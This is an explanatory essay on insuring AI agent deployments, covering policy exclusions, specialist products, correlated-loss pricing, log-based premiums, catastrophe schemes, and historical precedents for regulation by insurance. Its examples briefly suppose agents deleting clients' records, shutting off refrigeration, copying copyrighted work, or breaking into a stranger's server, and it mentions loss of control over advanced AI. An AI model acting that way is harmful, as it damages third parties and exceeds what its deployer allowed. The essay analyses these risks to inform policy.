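The number of insurers that have adopted the ISO forms is uncertain. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers had filed, but an insurer can file a form and never use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 "exclusion records" in force in August. If each record is one policy, the exclusions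 affect a tiny share of the millions of American businesses with liability insurance. If each record is an insurer's form for a whole state, they could affect far more. The headline of a September article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), suggests that each record is one policy.

Predictions of rapid adoption of the exclusions have often come from people who would gain from it. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, expected 95% of insurers to use them immediately. Use of the exclusions is growing, though. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* quotes the broker Gallagher as saying that they have started to appear in general liability policies, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, said in November that they were spreading through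 professional policies too.

The London insurance market has been slower. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* quotes the Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts wording for insurers at Lloyd's of London, as saying it is "waiting for an instruction" from the market to produce something.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer that can't exclude a risk it doesn't understand may refuse to cover the customer at all. This argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts and mostly needs cover for customers who slip on the floor, but it is much less useful to a company whose whole business runs on agents. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create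 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Competition may limit the exclusions. McMullin expects some insurers to cover the risk for an extra charge, because customers who use AI everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it.

### What the specialists sell

Testudo sells through Lloyd's and targets companies that use other firms' generative AI, for example in customer service. According to Independent Agent's description before the launch, the policy covers third-party claims for financial loss, injury, property damage, libel, intellectual property infringement and leaks of protected information. It is a claims-made policy, so it covers only claims made while it is in force. It doesn't cover the deployer's own losses, so Testudo would owe the maintenance company nothing if the company's agent wiped its own accounts.

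Testudo's cover for property damage concerns "reliance on, or interaction with, AI-generated outputs". This wording clearly fits a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice. It fits the cold store less well, because nobody read the agent's output before the cooling went off. An insurer might accept that the refrigeration controls "interacted" with the output, but a deployer of agents would want the insurer to confirm this in writing.

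The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) designed its insurance for agents. The policy covers both the companies that sell agents and their customers, and is triggered when an agent causes harm, such as when a sales agent exposes customers' personal data (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC first has auditors try to make the agent fail, using its own standard, AIUC-1, and bases the price partly on the results.

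Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), has long sold a narrower product that backs the performance guarantees AI vendors give their customers. It pays when a system makes more errors than the vendor promised. Armilla, a Canadian firm that also sells through Lloyd's, started with similar warranties and now covers legal claims against companies whose AI systems perform worse than expected. Underperformance is easy to measure, but a policy that pays only when it occurs can leave the worst accidents uncovered. If a vendor promises mistakes in no more than 2% of tasks and its agent makes them in 1%, the agent has met the guarantee even if one of those mistakes destroyed a warehouse full of food.

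Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on standalone AI policies at $50 million. They describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits ten to a hundred times too low for the largest deployers. A company with a few coding agents would rarely need $50 million of cover, but it may find nothing to buy in the state-approved, or "admitted", part of the American market. Rosanes reported in August that no admitted product replaced the cover that the exclusions remove.

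### How model developers insure themselves

Developers have more at stake than their customers, but fewer insurers are willing to cover them. Testudo planned to turn away companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, reasoning that their existing professional policies covered them. Insurers are now adding exclusions to those policies, among others.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks with help from the broker Aon, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Companies sometimes do this through a captive, an insurance company that they own. Fenwick recommends captives to other businesses to fill gaps between policies.

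A captive spreads the cost of a loss over time, but the loss still falls on the same owner. This may be sensible for a rich developer. Anthropic has more than enough cash to pay a $300 million claim itself, and buying insurance would mean paying for the insurer's costs and profit too. Third parties need a developer to have insurance only when it has little cash, or when a loss is so large that no single company could pay.

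Ordinary insurance works poorly for developers because there are so few of them and they train similar models by similar methods. An insurer that covers 10,000 bakeries can predict fairly well how many will burn down this year, but it can't make that kind of prediction for five developers.

### Why selling more policies may not help

There are enough deployers for insurers to cover them in the ordinary way, provided that their losses are mostly unrelated. The danger is accumulation risk, in which one cause produces losses on many policies at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that silent coverage, where policies neither expressly include nor exclude AI losses, has concentrated this risk around a few model developers, and that insurers have not modelled it.

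Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a separate 1% chance of a $500,000 loss in a year. The insurer should expect about 100 claims, costing $50 million in total. In most years it will get between 80 and 120 claims, so a modest reserve is enough.

Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs every one of them $500,000. The average yearly cost is still $50 million, or $5,000 per policy. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $5 billion in the other, so it would have to save 100 years of average losses to cover the claims.

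Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the part of this risk that an insurer can't remove by selling more policies. If a shared failure has probability *q* and raises the average loss per policy by *d* dollars, then however many policies the insurer sells, the standard deviation of its average loss per policy stays above roughly

*d* × √(*q* × (1 − *q*))

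With *q* at 1% and *d* at $500,000, this standard deviation is about $49,700 per policy, or about $497 million across 10,000 policies. When the customers' losses were separate, it was only about $5 million for the whole group. The insurer expects the same loss in both cases but needs far more capital when losses occur together, and customers pay for that capital through their premiums.

Real deployers are somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Elsewhere in their report, Trout and colleagues describe it more exactly as a share of the market in which businesses pay to connect their software to models. Heavy users count for more than light ones in such a figure, so it shows that the market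 is concentrated, but not that 80% of an insurer's customers would fail together.

The overlap is smaller because each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, and many software companies keep a rival's model as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not when a customer's agent has already deleted the records. Companies with different models can still share a cloud provider, a popular add-on or a weakness common to all language models. A single court ruling can also raise the cost of thousands of claims at once.

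For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures that start with the model provider. The exclusion is hard to apply. To use it against the maintenance company, the insurer would have to show that the model misread the schedule and that the company's own instructions weren't to blame. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the same request on the bare model, which requires detailed logs and possibly the provider's cooperation.

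Insurers also have to decide what counts as one loss. Suppose the maintenance company is insured for up to $1 million per event, and a faulty model update leads its agent to do $200,000 of damage at each of 30 clients. The insurer owes at most $1 million if the 30 accidents count as one event, but could owe $6 million if they count as 30, unless the policy also caps the total for the year. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the two plane crashes counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues want AI policies to define this, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

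### Setting a price from an agent's logs

Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims. Few claims involving agents exist, and records of last year's agents may reveal little about this year's. Xu and colleagues propose basing prices on logs of what each agent does.

Their method sorts an agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It scores each one on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. Reading a file scores zero, because it leaves nothing to undo. The method then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the loss *L* that the insurer would have to pay. The premium is

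premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected *L* + *λ* × average *L* in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses *θ* to cover its costs and profit, and *λ* to pay for the capital it must hold against bad outcomes. If the expected loss is $1,000, losses in the worst 5% of cases average $12,000, *θ* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.1, the premium is 1.2 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $12,000 = $2,400. Two agents with the same expected loss can therefore have very different premiums if one of them occasionally does something disastrous.

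The same estimates show when to interrupt an agent. A control is worth using when it reduces the expected claim by at least its cost. Suppose human approval costs $40 and cuts the chance of wrongly deleting a database from 1% to 0.2%. If the database is worth $10,000, approval reduces the expected claim by $80, so the agent should wait for it. For a test copy worth $1,000, the reduction is only $8, so the agent should proceed without approval.

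Xu and colleagues compared this with charging every customer of the same product the same price. In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 per task under the single price to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers then left, and the price rose for those who remained, a case of adverse selection.

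More accurate prices did not prevent any losses, so Xu and colleagues used the logs to decide when to step in. They tested this rule on 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same protection but had to review 51% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the log-based rule.

These results are much weaker evidence than they appear. The customers in the pricing test were invented. The coding records were real, but Xu and colleagues assigned them hypothetical losses, which they calculated with their own rules, partly from the same logs that they then used to set prices and choose controls. A method will usually predict losses well if its designers derived those losses from its inputs. Expert auditors accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, which shows that the rules were sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge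 that this does not show the dollar amounts were right.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether their score could separate riskier coding runs from safer ones, which gives a better idea of how much can be learned from the logs. The score put a pair of runs in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer could still profit from that modest advantage, but it couldn't expect to price each task to within a few hundred dollars.

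The method also requires an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions, so that the insurer has similar tasks to compare. Xu and colleagues consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable by itself. The refrigeration agent might qualify, but an assistant that both books gym classes and files tax returns probably wouldn't.

### Could cover reach billions by 2030?

Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 a large company could buy billions of dollars of affirmative coverage for its agents. No insurer would sell it all in one policy, so the company would buy a "tower", as big companies already do, where one insurer pays the first part of a loss, another pays the next part, and so on. Even a $1 billion tower would be a twentyfold increase from today's $50 million in about four years.

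The forecast by Trout and colleagues depends on insurers cooperating, for instance by pooling accident data and agreeing on policy wording. Their best argument is that insurers have already priced a dangerous new technology with little data. Early insurers of nuclear power estimated one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which later experience showed to be roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000. Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers can test an agent directly, as engineers crash-test a car, instead of waiting for claims.

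Demand seems to exist. In a survey from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, over 90% of business leaders wanted cover designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. But respondents didn't have to buy anything, and an extra 10% may fall far short of the cost of covering losses that could hit thousands of customers at once.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. After roughly three decades, it brings in about $16 billion a year in premiums worldwide, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers only 1% to 10% of the economy's cyber losses. Even an insured business recovers just 28% of the cost of an average breach. Trout and colleagues blame a lack of cooperation between insurers, which AI insurers could in principle avoid. But insurers still have the same strong reasons to keep their data from competitors.

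Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which would gain from this growth. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman in 2025 that the market for agent insurance would reach $500 billion by 2030, about 30 times the current size of cyber insurance. The report by Trout and colleagues is more cautious. Its many co-authors include people from established insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, although, according to a note, they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The report also openly discusses the obstacles, including the possibility that a few enormous losses will make premiums unaffordable. Billions in cover by 2030 is best read as what the industry could achieve if nearly everything went well.

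### Losses too large for any insurer

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for catastrophes of up to about $50 billion, such as a widespread failure at a major supplier. They think insurers could offer almost no cover for larger ones, such as an attack with an AI-designed disease or a loss of control over advanced AI systems.

They also worry about how insurers would react to an AI disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders needed that cover to satisfy their lenders, so flights and construction projects stopped until governments stepped in. In their scenario, an AI disaster that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy trillions if insurers withdrew and companies stopped using AI. They don't estimate how likely this is.

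One proposal from Trout and colleagues is a mutual, an insurer that the leading AI developers would own together. American nuclear operators have one, and it gives each of them a reason to watch the others' safety. An AI mutual would have far fewer members, and a weakness common to all their models could leave every member needing a payout at once. Trout and colleagues accept that the mutual would need outside capital.

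Some of that could come from catastrophe bonds. Investors hand over, say, $100 million and receive high interest. If the stated catastrophe happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims; otherwise, the investors get it back. Because they pay up front, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay later. But the bonds are an expensive way to buy cover, and they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. Investors would also have to judge the chance of an AI catastrophe while knowing much less than the developers.

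American law on nuclear accidents makes ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage and the nuclear industry as a whole about the next $13 billion, with the government paying last. Under the same arrangement for AI, a $20 billion accident would cost insurers $500 million, developers $13 billion and taxpayers $6.5 billion. If five developers split their part equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, including the four that had nothing to do with the accident. Trout and colleagues see this shared liability as an advantage because it would give developers a reason to object to a competitor's carelessness.

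A public guarantee can also encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal programme for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard. They suggest that the government charge developers for its guarantee and require them to meet security standards in return. Without a formal scheme, the government would probably still rescue victims and important companies after a large enough disaster, but without having collected premiums or set conditions beforehand.

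## Does insurance make firms contain their agents better?

A private insurer can make its customers more careful by setting conditions for cover, as Trout and colleagues want the government to do. An insurer loses money when a customer has an accident, so it has a reason to prevent one. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because customers who are covered have less reason to be careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh this loss of caution. His employer, AIUC, did not fund the article.

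The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are optimistic about insurance. In an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank, they argue that government regulators usually have no special knowledge of a risk and don't earn more for doing their job well, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk.

### How insurance changes a customer's spending

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers act like regulators, including pricing, loss prevention services and research. An insurer covering AI agents has four main tools. It can refuse to cover an agent that runs outside a sandbox, charge less to customers that contain their agents well, monitor the agents' logs during the policy period, and study past claims to find out which controls would have prevented them.

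The company in the earlier worked example would lose $1 million in a breach and, without insurance, would spend about $21,600 on containment. Suppose an insurer covers 80% of that loss for a fixed premium. The company now has only $200,000 at stake, so it cuts its spending to about $4,100, and the chance of a breach rises from 3.2% to 7.1%. If the insurer can see exactly how much the company spends and adjusts the premium to match the risk, the company goes back to spending $21,600.

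But the company would have spent that much with no insurance at all, so the insurer has only fixed a problem that it created. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose criticisms Trout discusses, doubt that insurers often achieve more than this. To do so, an insurer has to know something that the customer doesn't, or make the customer pay for losses it would otherwise ignore. For instance, a company that badly underestimates its risk, like the one described earlier, spends too little. An insurer that knew the true risk and priced its cover accordingly would give the company a reason to spend $21,600.

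Competition can discourage insurers from making this effort. Suppose an insurer spends $5,000 testing a customer's agent, and the resulting fixes cut the customer's expected claims from $10,000 a year to $6,000. After a year, the insurer is still $1,000 short of recovering the cost. A competitor that didn't pay for the testing can then offer the now safer customer a cheaper policy. Strong competition may also lead insurers to loosen their entry requirements, because a customer who dislikes one insurer's questions can go to another.

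### Anaesthesia

The best-known success comes from medicine. In the 1970s, American anaesthetists faced rising premiums for malpractice insurance. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded with the Closed Claims Project, which gathers confidential data on claims and uses it to work out safer practices. According to Trout and colleagues, anaesthetists who adopted those practices got premium cuts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

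Insurance can account for only part of this improvement. Deaths had been falling for decades before the project began. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 for 1940, so on these figures anaesthesia had become ten times safer before insurers pooled any claims. Estimates of the later fall vary. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* describes a two- or threefold improvement since the 1980s, whereas a review cited in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* reports a twentyfold improvement, to 1 in 200,000, without any test of statistical significance.

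Other things also changed in those years. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions better monitoring devices, new professional standards and a 1982 television documentary about deaths and brain damage under anaesthesia. One of the devices was the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* reports that in trials it reduced cases of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no significant effect on deaths, which were too rare for the trials to detect a difference. If researchers can't isolate a device's effect on deaths even in trials, they have little hope of isolating the effect of a premium discount.

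Still, insurance probably helped. According to the tribute to Aoyagi, the high cost of malpractice cover started the discussions that led to Harvard's safety guidelines in 1983. Claims data then helped doctors see what to fix.

At today's prices, a similar discount would give firms much less incentive to contain their agents. Trout puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability cover at 0.3% to 3% of the policy's limit, so $1 million of cover costs between $3,000 and $30,000 a year. A 25% discount would save at most $7,500. The team of ten developers described earlier spends $115,000 a year reviewing its agents' actions, and $7,500 would pay for about two minutes of each developer's daily half-hour of review.

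### Cars and nuclear power

Car insurers influenced manufacturers, who don't buy the policies, by setting up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the difference to design changes that the ratings prompted. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, which allows regulators to raise the legal minimum, and the institute then makes its own criteria stricter. A body that similarly rated AI models or sandboxes could help even deployers without insurance.

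The evidence on drivers is mixed. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. But he cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers took out insurance. Insurers may therefore make customers safer by monitoring them, but insurance alone may make them less safe.

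After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realised they were carrying large uninsured losses. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs accreditation and peer inspections and pools data on incidents, and backed it with a mutual insurer that gives discounts for good performance. A separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, employs its own nuclear engineers and bases premiums partly on what they find at each plant.

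Serious incidents such as partial core melts have since declined sharply. But the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the effect of insurance is hard to isolate, as it is in anaesthesia. In the AI debate, these success stories also come largely from Trout and his co-authors, who want insurers to play a bigger role but warn that such results are not the default.

### The record of cyber insurance

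Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with insurance for agents, and its record is much less encouraging. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues examined insurers' policies, security questionnaires and pricing formulas to find out whether insurers could tell risky customers from safe ones. According to their summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many of the policies had a simple flat rate based on expected loss. Others took account of the customer's revenue or industry, and the more sophisticated ones also used answers about security controls. A customer on a flat rate would have paid the same premium after improving its security.

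The answers may not have been very informative anyway. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) studied 24 application forms from British and American insurers and explained that applicants typically assess themselves. The problem would be worse with agents. A deployer could truthfully say on a form that it uses Claude Code's sandbox without closing any of the gaps in the sandbox's default settings. An insurer would need to see the settings, and preferably try to break out of the sandbox.

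Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why insurers didn't do more checking of this kind. Brokers and customers pressed them to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insisted on a proper inspection risked losing the business. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which controls worked. After a breach, the lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims might use that information in court. The missing records made later breaches harder to prevent.

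Attackers also changed their methods faster than insurers could learn from claims. A surge in ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Talesh's 2025 book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, based on interviews, observation and industry documents, concludes that the security services insurers offer with their policies are "largely symbolic" and make customers look responsible without making their data much safer. Talesh also found that government agencies came to defer to insurers' practices without evidence that those practices worked.

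Insurers have improved since then. Trout and colleagues note that insurers now broadly agree on some minimum controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, and think that adopting this requirement earlier would have blunted the ransomware surge. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. Help Net Security reports that the latest claims study by the insurer At-Bay covers more than 100,000 policy-years and shows claims becoming 7% more frequent in a year. The increase doesn't prove that the controls failed, because attackers may have improved too. But with that much data, an insurer could compare similar customers with and without a particular control, if somebody had recorded which ones had it.

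### Do agents resemble the successes?

People pooled what they knew about accidents in anaesthesia, motoring and nuclear power. Sharing data should be easier for agents than it was for cyber insurance in one respect. Trout and colleagues point out that data on how often a model makes things up wouldn't help an attacker or reveal anyone's personal details. But the large cyber insurers didn't form a partnership to share data until 2021, decades after the first policies. Schwarcz and Wolff add that companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and that victims may never learn that AI was involved. They would rather governments required reports than wait for insurers to gather the data.

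In the successful cases, insurers also avoided much of the competition that discourages safety work. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires, and car insurers compete for drivers but jointly fund a single research institute. Insurers of agents have no such arrangement, and many are leaving the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers are now regulating AI "by withdrawal", excluding the risk instead of setting standards for covering it. A deployer without this cover gets no inspection, advice or discount, but the exclusion also avoids moral hazard.

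Agents also change much faster than cars or reactors. Trout and his co-authors estimate that one cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants, ten years for cars and eight months for agents. They see this as an opportunity, because developers can apply lessons from an accident to the next version within a year. But they report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year policy an agent could handle tasks eight times as long as at the start, and claims from the first month would be a poor guide to the risk in the last month. Insurers would have to rely on repeated testing, which is expensive, especially for small customers.

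Finally, a patient injured under anaesthesia could usually work out whom to sue. This can be much harder with agents. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents to collect material, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted work. The user can argue that the request was lawful. Mukherjee and Chang think courts could still trace the blame to people by examining how the agent pursued its goal and what safeguards its makers had built in. Until courts settle on a method, insurers will find it hard to predict who will owe what.

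When fault is uncertain, insurers can also cut claims more cheaply by hiring better lawyers than by preventing accidents. Trout regards this as the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. Clear and strict liability would help because it leaves less to argue about in court, which makes prevention the better investment. Under negligence, an insurer that dominates a market may even prefer low industry standards, because courts often judge a company's care by what its competitors do.

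### Policies that cover only the deployer's own losses

Even an insurer that chooses and monitors its customers well has a reason to prevent only the losses it pays for. Suppose a deployer insures itself against damage to its own records, and its agent could delete both those records and a client's. The insurer will want the deployer to keep good backups of its own records. Backups reduce claims as well as stopping the deletion would, and probably cost less, but they don't help the client.

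Insurance of this kind can leave third parties worse off. In the worked example, the company bought cover for 80% of its own loss at a fixed premium and cut its spending to $4,100, which raised the expected loss to third parties from about $94,900 to about $212,100. Even if the premium perfectly tracked the company's care, the company would still spend far less than the $53,200 that would be best for everyone.

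The nuclear mutual also covers its members' own losses. Its inspections still protect people who live near the plants, because an accident bad enough to harm them will usually wreck the reactor too. An agent, by contrast, can harm a third party without disrupting its deployer's own systems, for example by breaking into a stranger's server.

Liability insurance covers harm to others only when the law makes the policyholder pay for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, criticizes the state's advisers for treating insurance as enough by itself. Without liability, an insurer has no third-party claims to prevent.

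### Would mandatory cover help?

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some harms from AI and compulsory insurance for some uses of it, as many places already require of drivers. Compulsory insurance would help victims when the company responsible can't pay. Whether it would prevent accidents depends on how insurers set premiums.

Suppose the law requires the strictly liable company from the earlier example, which has only $1.5 million in assets, to buy $3 million of insurance for harm to third parties. The company still bears its own $1 million loss.

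| Insurance for third parties | Company's spending on containment | Chance of a breach | Third parties' losses paid after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28,700 | 2.6% | $500,000 |
| Compulsory, with a flat premium | $21,600 | 3.2% | $3 million |
| Compulsory, with a premium that falls by 50 cents for each dollar cut from expected claims | $40,000 | 2.0% | $3 million |
| Compulsory, with a premium that falls by a full dollar | $53,200 | 1.6% | $3 million |

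With a flat premium, the law would make breaches more common, because the company would no longer risk losing the rest of its assets to its victims. The premium doesn't have to be very accurate to avoid this. In this example, compulsory cover makes the company more careful if the premium falls by more than about 17 cents for each dollar that containment cuts from expected claims. Many of the cyber policies Romanosky and his colleagues examined would not have met even that threshold.

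History offers some support for compulsory insurance. In the early 1900s, American states made employers insure their workers against injury and clarified who was liable. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout and colleagues credit better technology and safety practices for the fall, and insurers for helping to spread them. But insurers may find it harder to check what an agent can reach than whether a factory machine has a guard.

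Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve very little. If every developer and deployer had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, the largest developers would insure themselves through companies they own, and other insurers would sell cheap policies and wait for claims. He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover for specific catastrophes, with limits of at least $2 billion and no self-insurance. He argues that insurers work hardest to prevent losses that could ruin them. Research on pollution insurance partly supports this. Cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents, while cover for small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made the pollution worse.

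Such cover would be difficult to buy. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects most insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

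Even a $2 billion policy would not fully cover a large enough disaster. An essay in Noema points out that once the damage from a possible disaster exceeds a company's assets and insurance combined, any further damage costs the company nothing. Weil and colleagues would address this by expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A company could then have to pay for a near miss, before any disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

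Trout's proposal would leave out ordinary deployers because inspecting thousands of small customers costs too much, and because people in the industry told him that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million. A company that pays a few thousand dollars a year for cover can expect a questionnaire rather than an inspection. Preventing harm would still depend on that company taking care without an insurer's help. If it didn't, anyone its agent harmed would depend on it having enough money to pay.

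## How did earlier security markets set their standards?

A small deployer that no insurer will inspect can still look for a product that someone competent has tested. Buyers of light switches, card terminals, operating systems and web services have long relied on certificates for this, though some certificates meant much more than others.

We can compare earlier security markets by who wrote each standard, who paid the tester, who lost money if the test was wrong, and what happened to safety. The effect on safety is the hardest to judge, because laws, technology and bargaining power often changed at the same time.

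### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where builders had run miles of untried electrical wiring through halls of plaster and jute. They brought in William Merrill, an electrical inspector in Boston, and agreed to cover the fair partly because of his inspections. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers then backed the permanent laboratory that Merrill opened in 1894 and that became UL.

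The insurers wanted honest results because they had to pay for any fire caused by a dangerous switch that Merrill passed. The tests were also cheap. Brady, in *129 Years*, puts the laboratory's first equipment at $350, and in 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 each. The insurers paid through their associations, so no single insurer had to fund tests that its competitors could use for free.

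UL split financially from the insurers' national board in 1917 and was then funded by fees from manufacturers. This could have ruined it, since a manufacturer would rather pay a lenient tester. But manufacturers had to pay whether or not their product passed, and only about half of products passed around that time. UL's inspectors also visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the sample. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, had to approve the laboratory's findings. Insurers no longer paid for the tests, but they still helped determine the value of UL's label. By 1923 UL was issuing 50 million labels a month, up from 50 million a year in 1915.

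These details come from UL's own history, which naturally presents its methods favorably. For evidence on safety, Trout and colleagues cite a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL introduced a standard for it in 1996, and America's model electrical code began to require it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

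That is weak evidence for the standard's effect, because the code applies mainly to new or rewired homes, other kinds of home fire also became less common, and wiring and appliances improved. Once a state adopts the code, the law also accounts for part of any effect. In its early years, UL also benefited from the market power of fire insurers, who acted together. A property owner who couldn't get insurance would have struggled to borrow money.

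The insurers' potential losses also affected which dangers the testers looked for. UL and the insurers' board helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools because it resists fire. According to UL's history, asbestos also saved many lives, which may well be true. But people who breathed in its dust became ill many years later. Fire insurers didn't pay for those illnesses, so they had no financial reason to investigate the material's other effects.

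### Payment cards

American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Banks therefore bear much of the cost when a shop leaks card numbers, while the shop may lose little. In 2004 five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, issued a joint security standard called PCI DSS to make shops more careful. Banks still owned Visa and Mastercard at the time, so they had a strong influence on the standard.

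The card networks impose PCI DSS by contract. If a shop breaks the rules, a network can fine the shop's bank, which normally passes the fine on to the shop. Few shops can afford to refuse cards, so the standard spread without a general law requiring it. Larger shops hire an outside assessor from an approved list, while many small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Some of the worst breaches hit companies that had passed their security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments, passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach that turned out to involve about 130 million cards, and it later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. Its assessor, Trustwave, faced no comparable bill at the time, though two of Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave for $30 million in 2018. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September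 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers.

Visa's chief risk officer said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant with the PCI standard at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators examine a company much more closely after a breach and can usually find a lapse among hundreds of requirements. A fair test would examine similar companies that had not been breached. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, found that the share of organisations in full compliance at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. If most companies have a lapse, finding one at a breached company does little to explain the breach.

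The card networks had a clearer success when they directly changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the cost generally fell on whichever side, the shop or the card's issuer, had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had upgraded. Much of that drop was due to the chip itself, which is far harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and some criminals moved to online fraud. But the new rule gave shops a reason to buy chip terminals, and it didn't depend on an assessor's opinion.

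### Common Criteria

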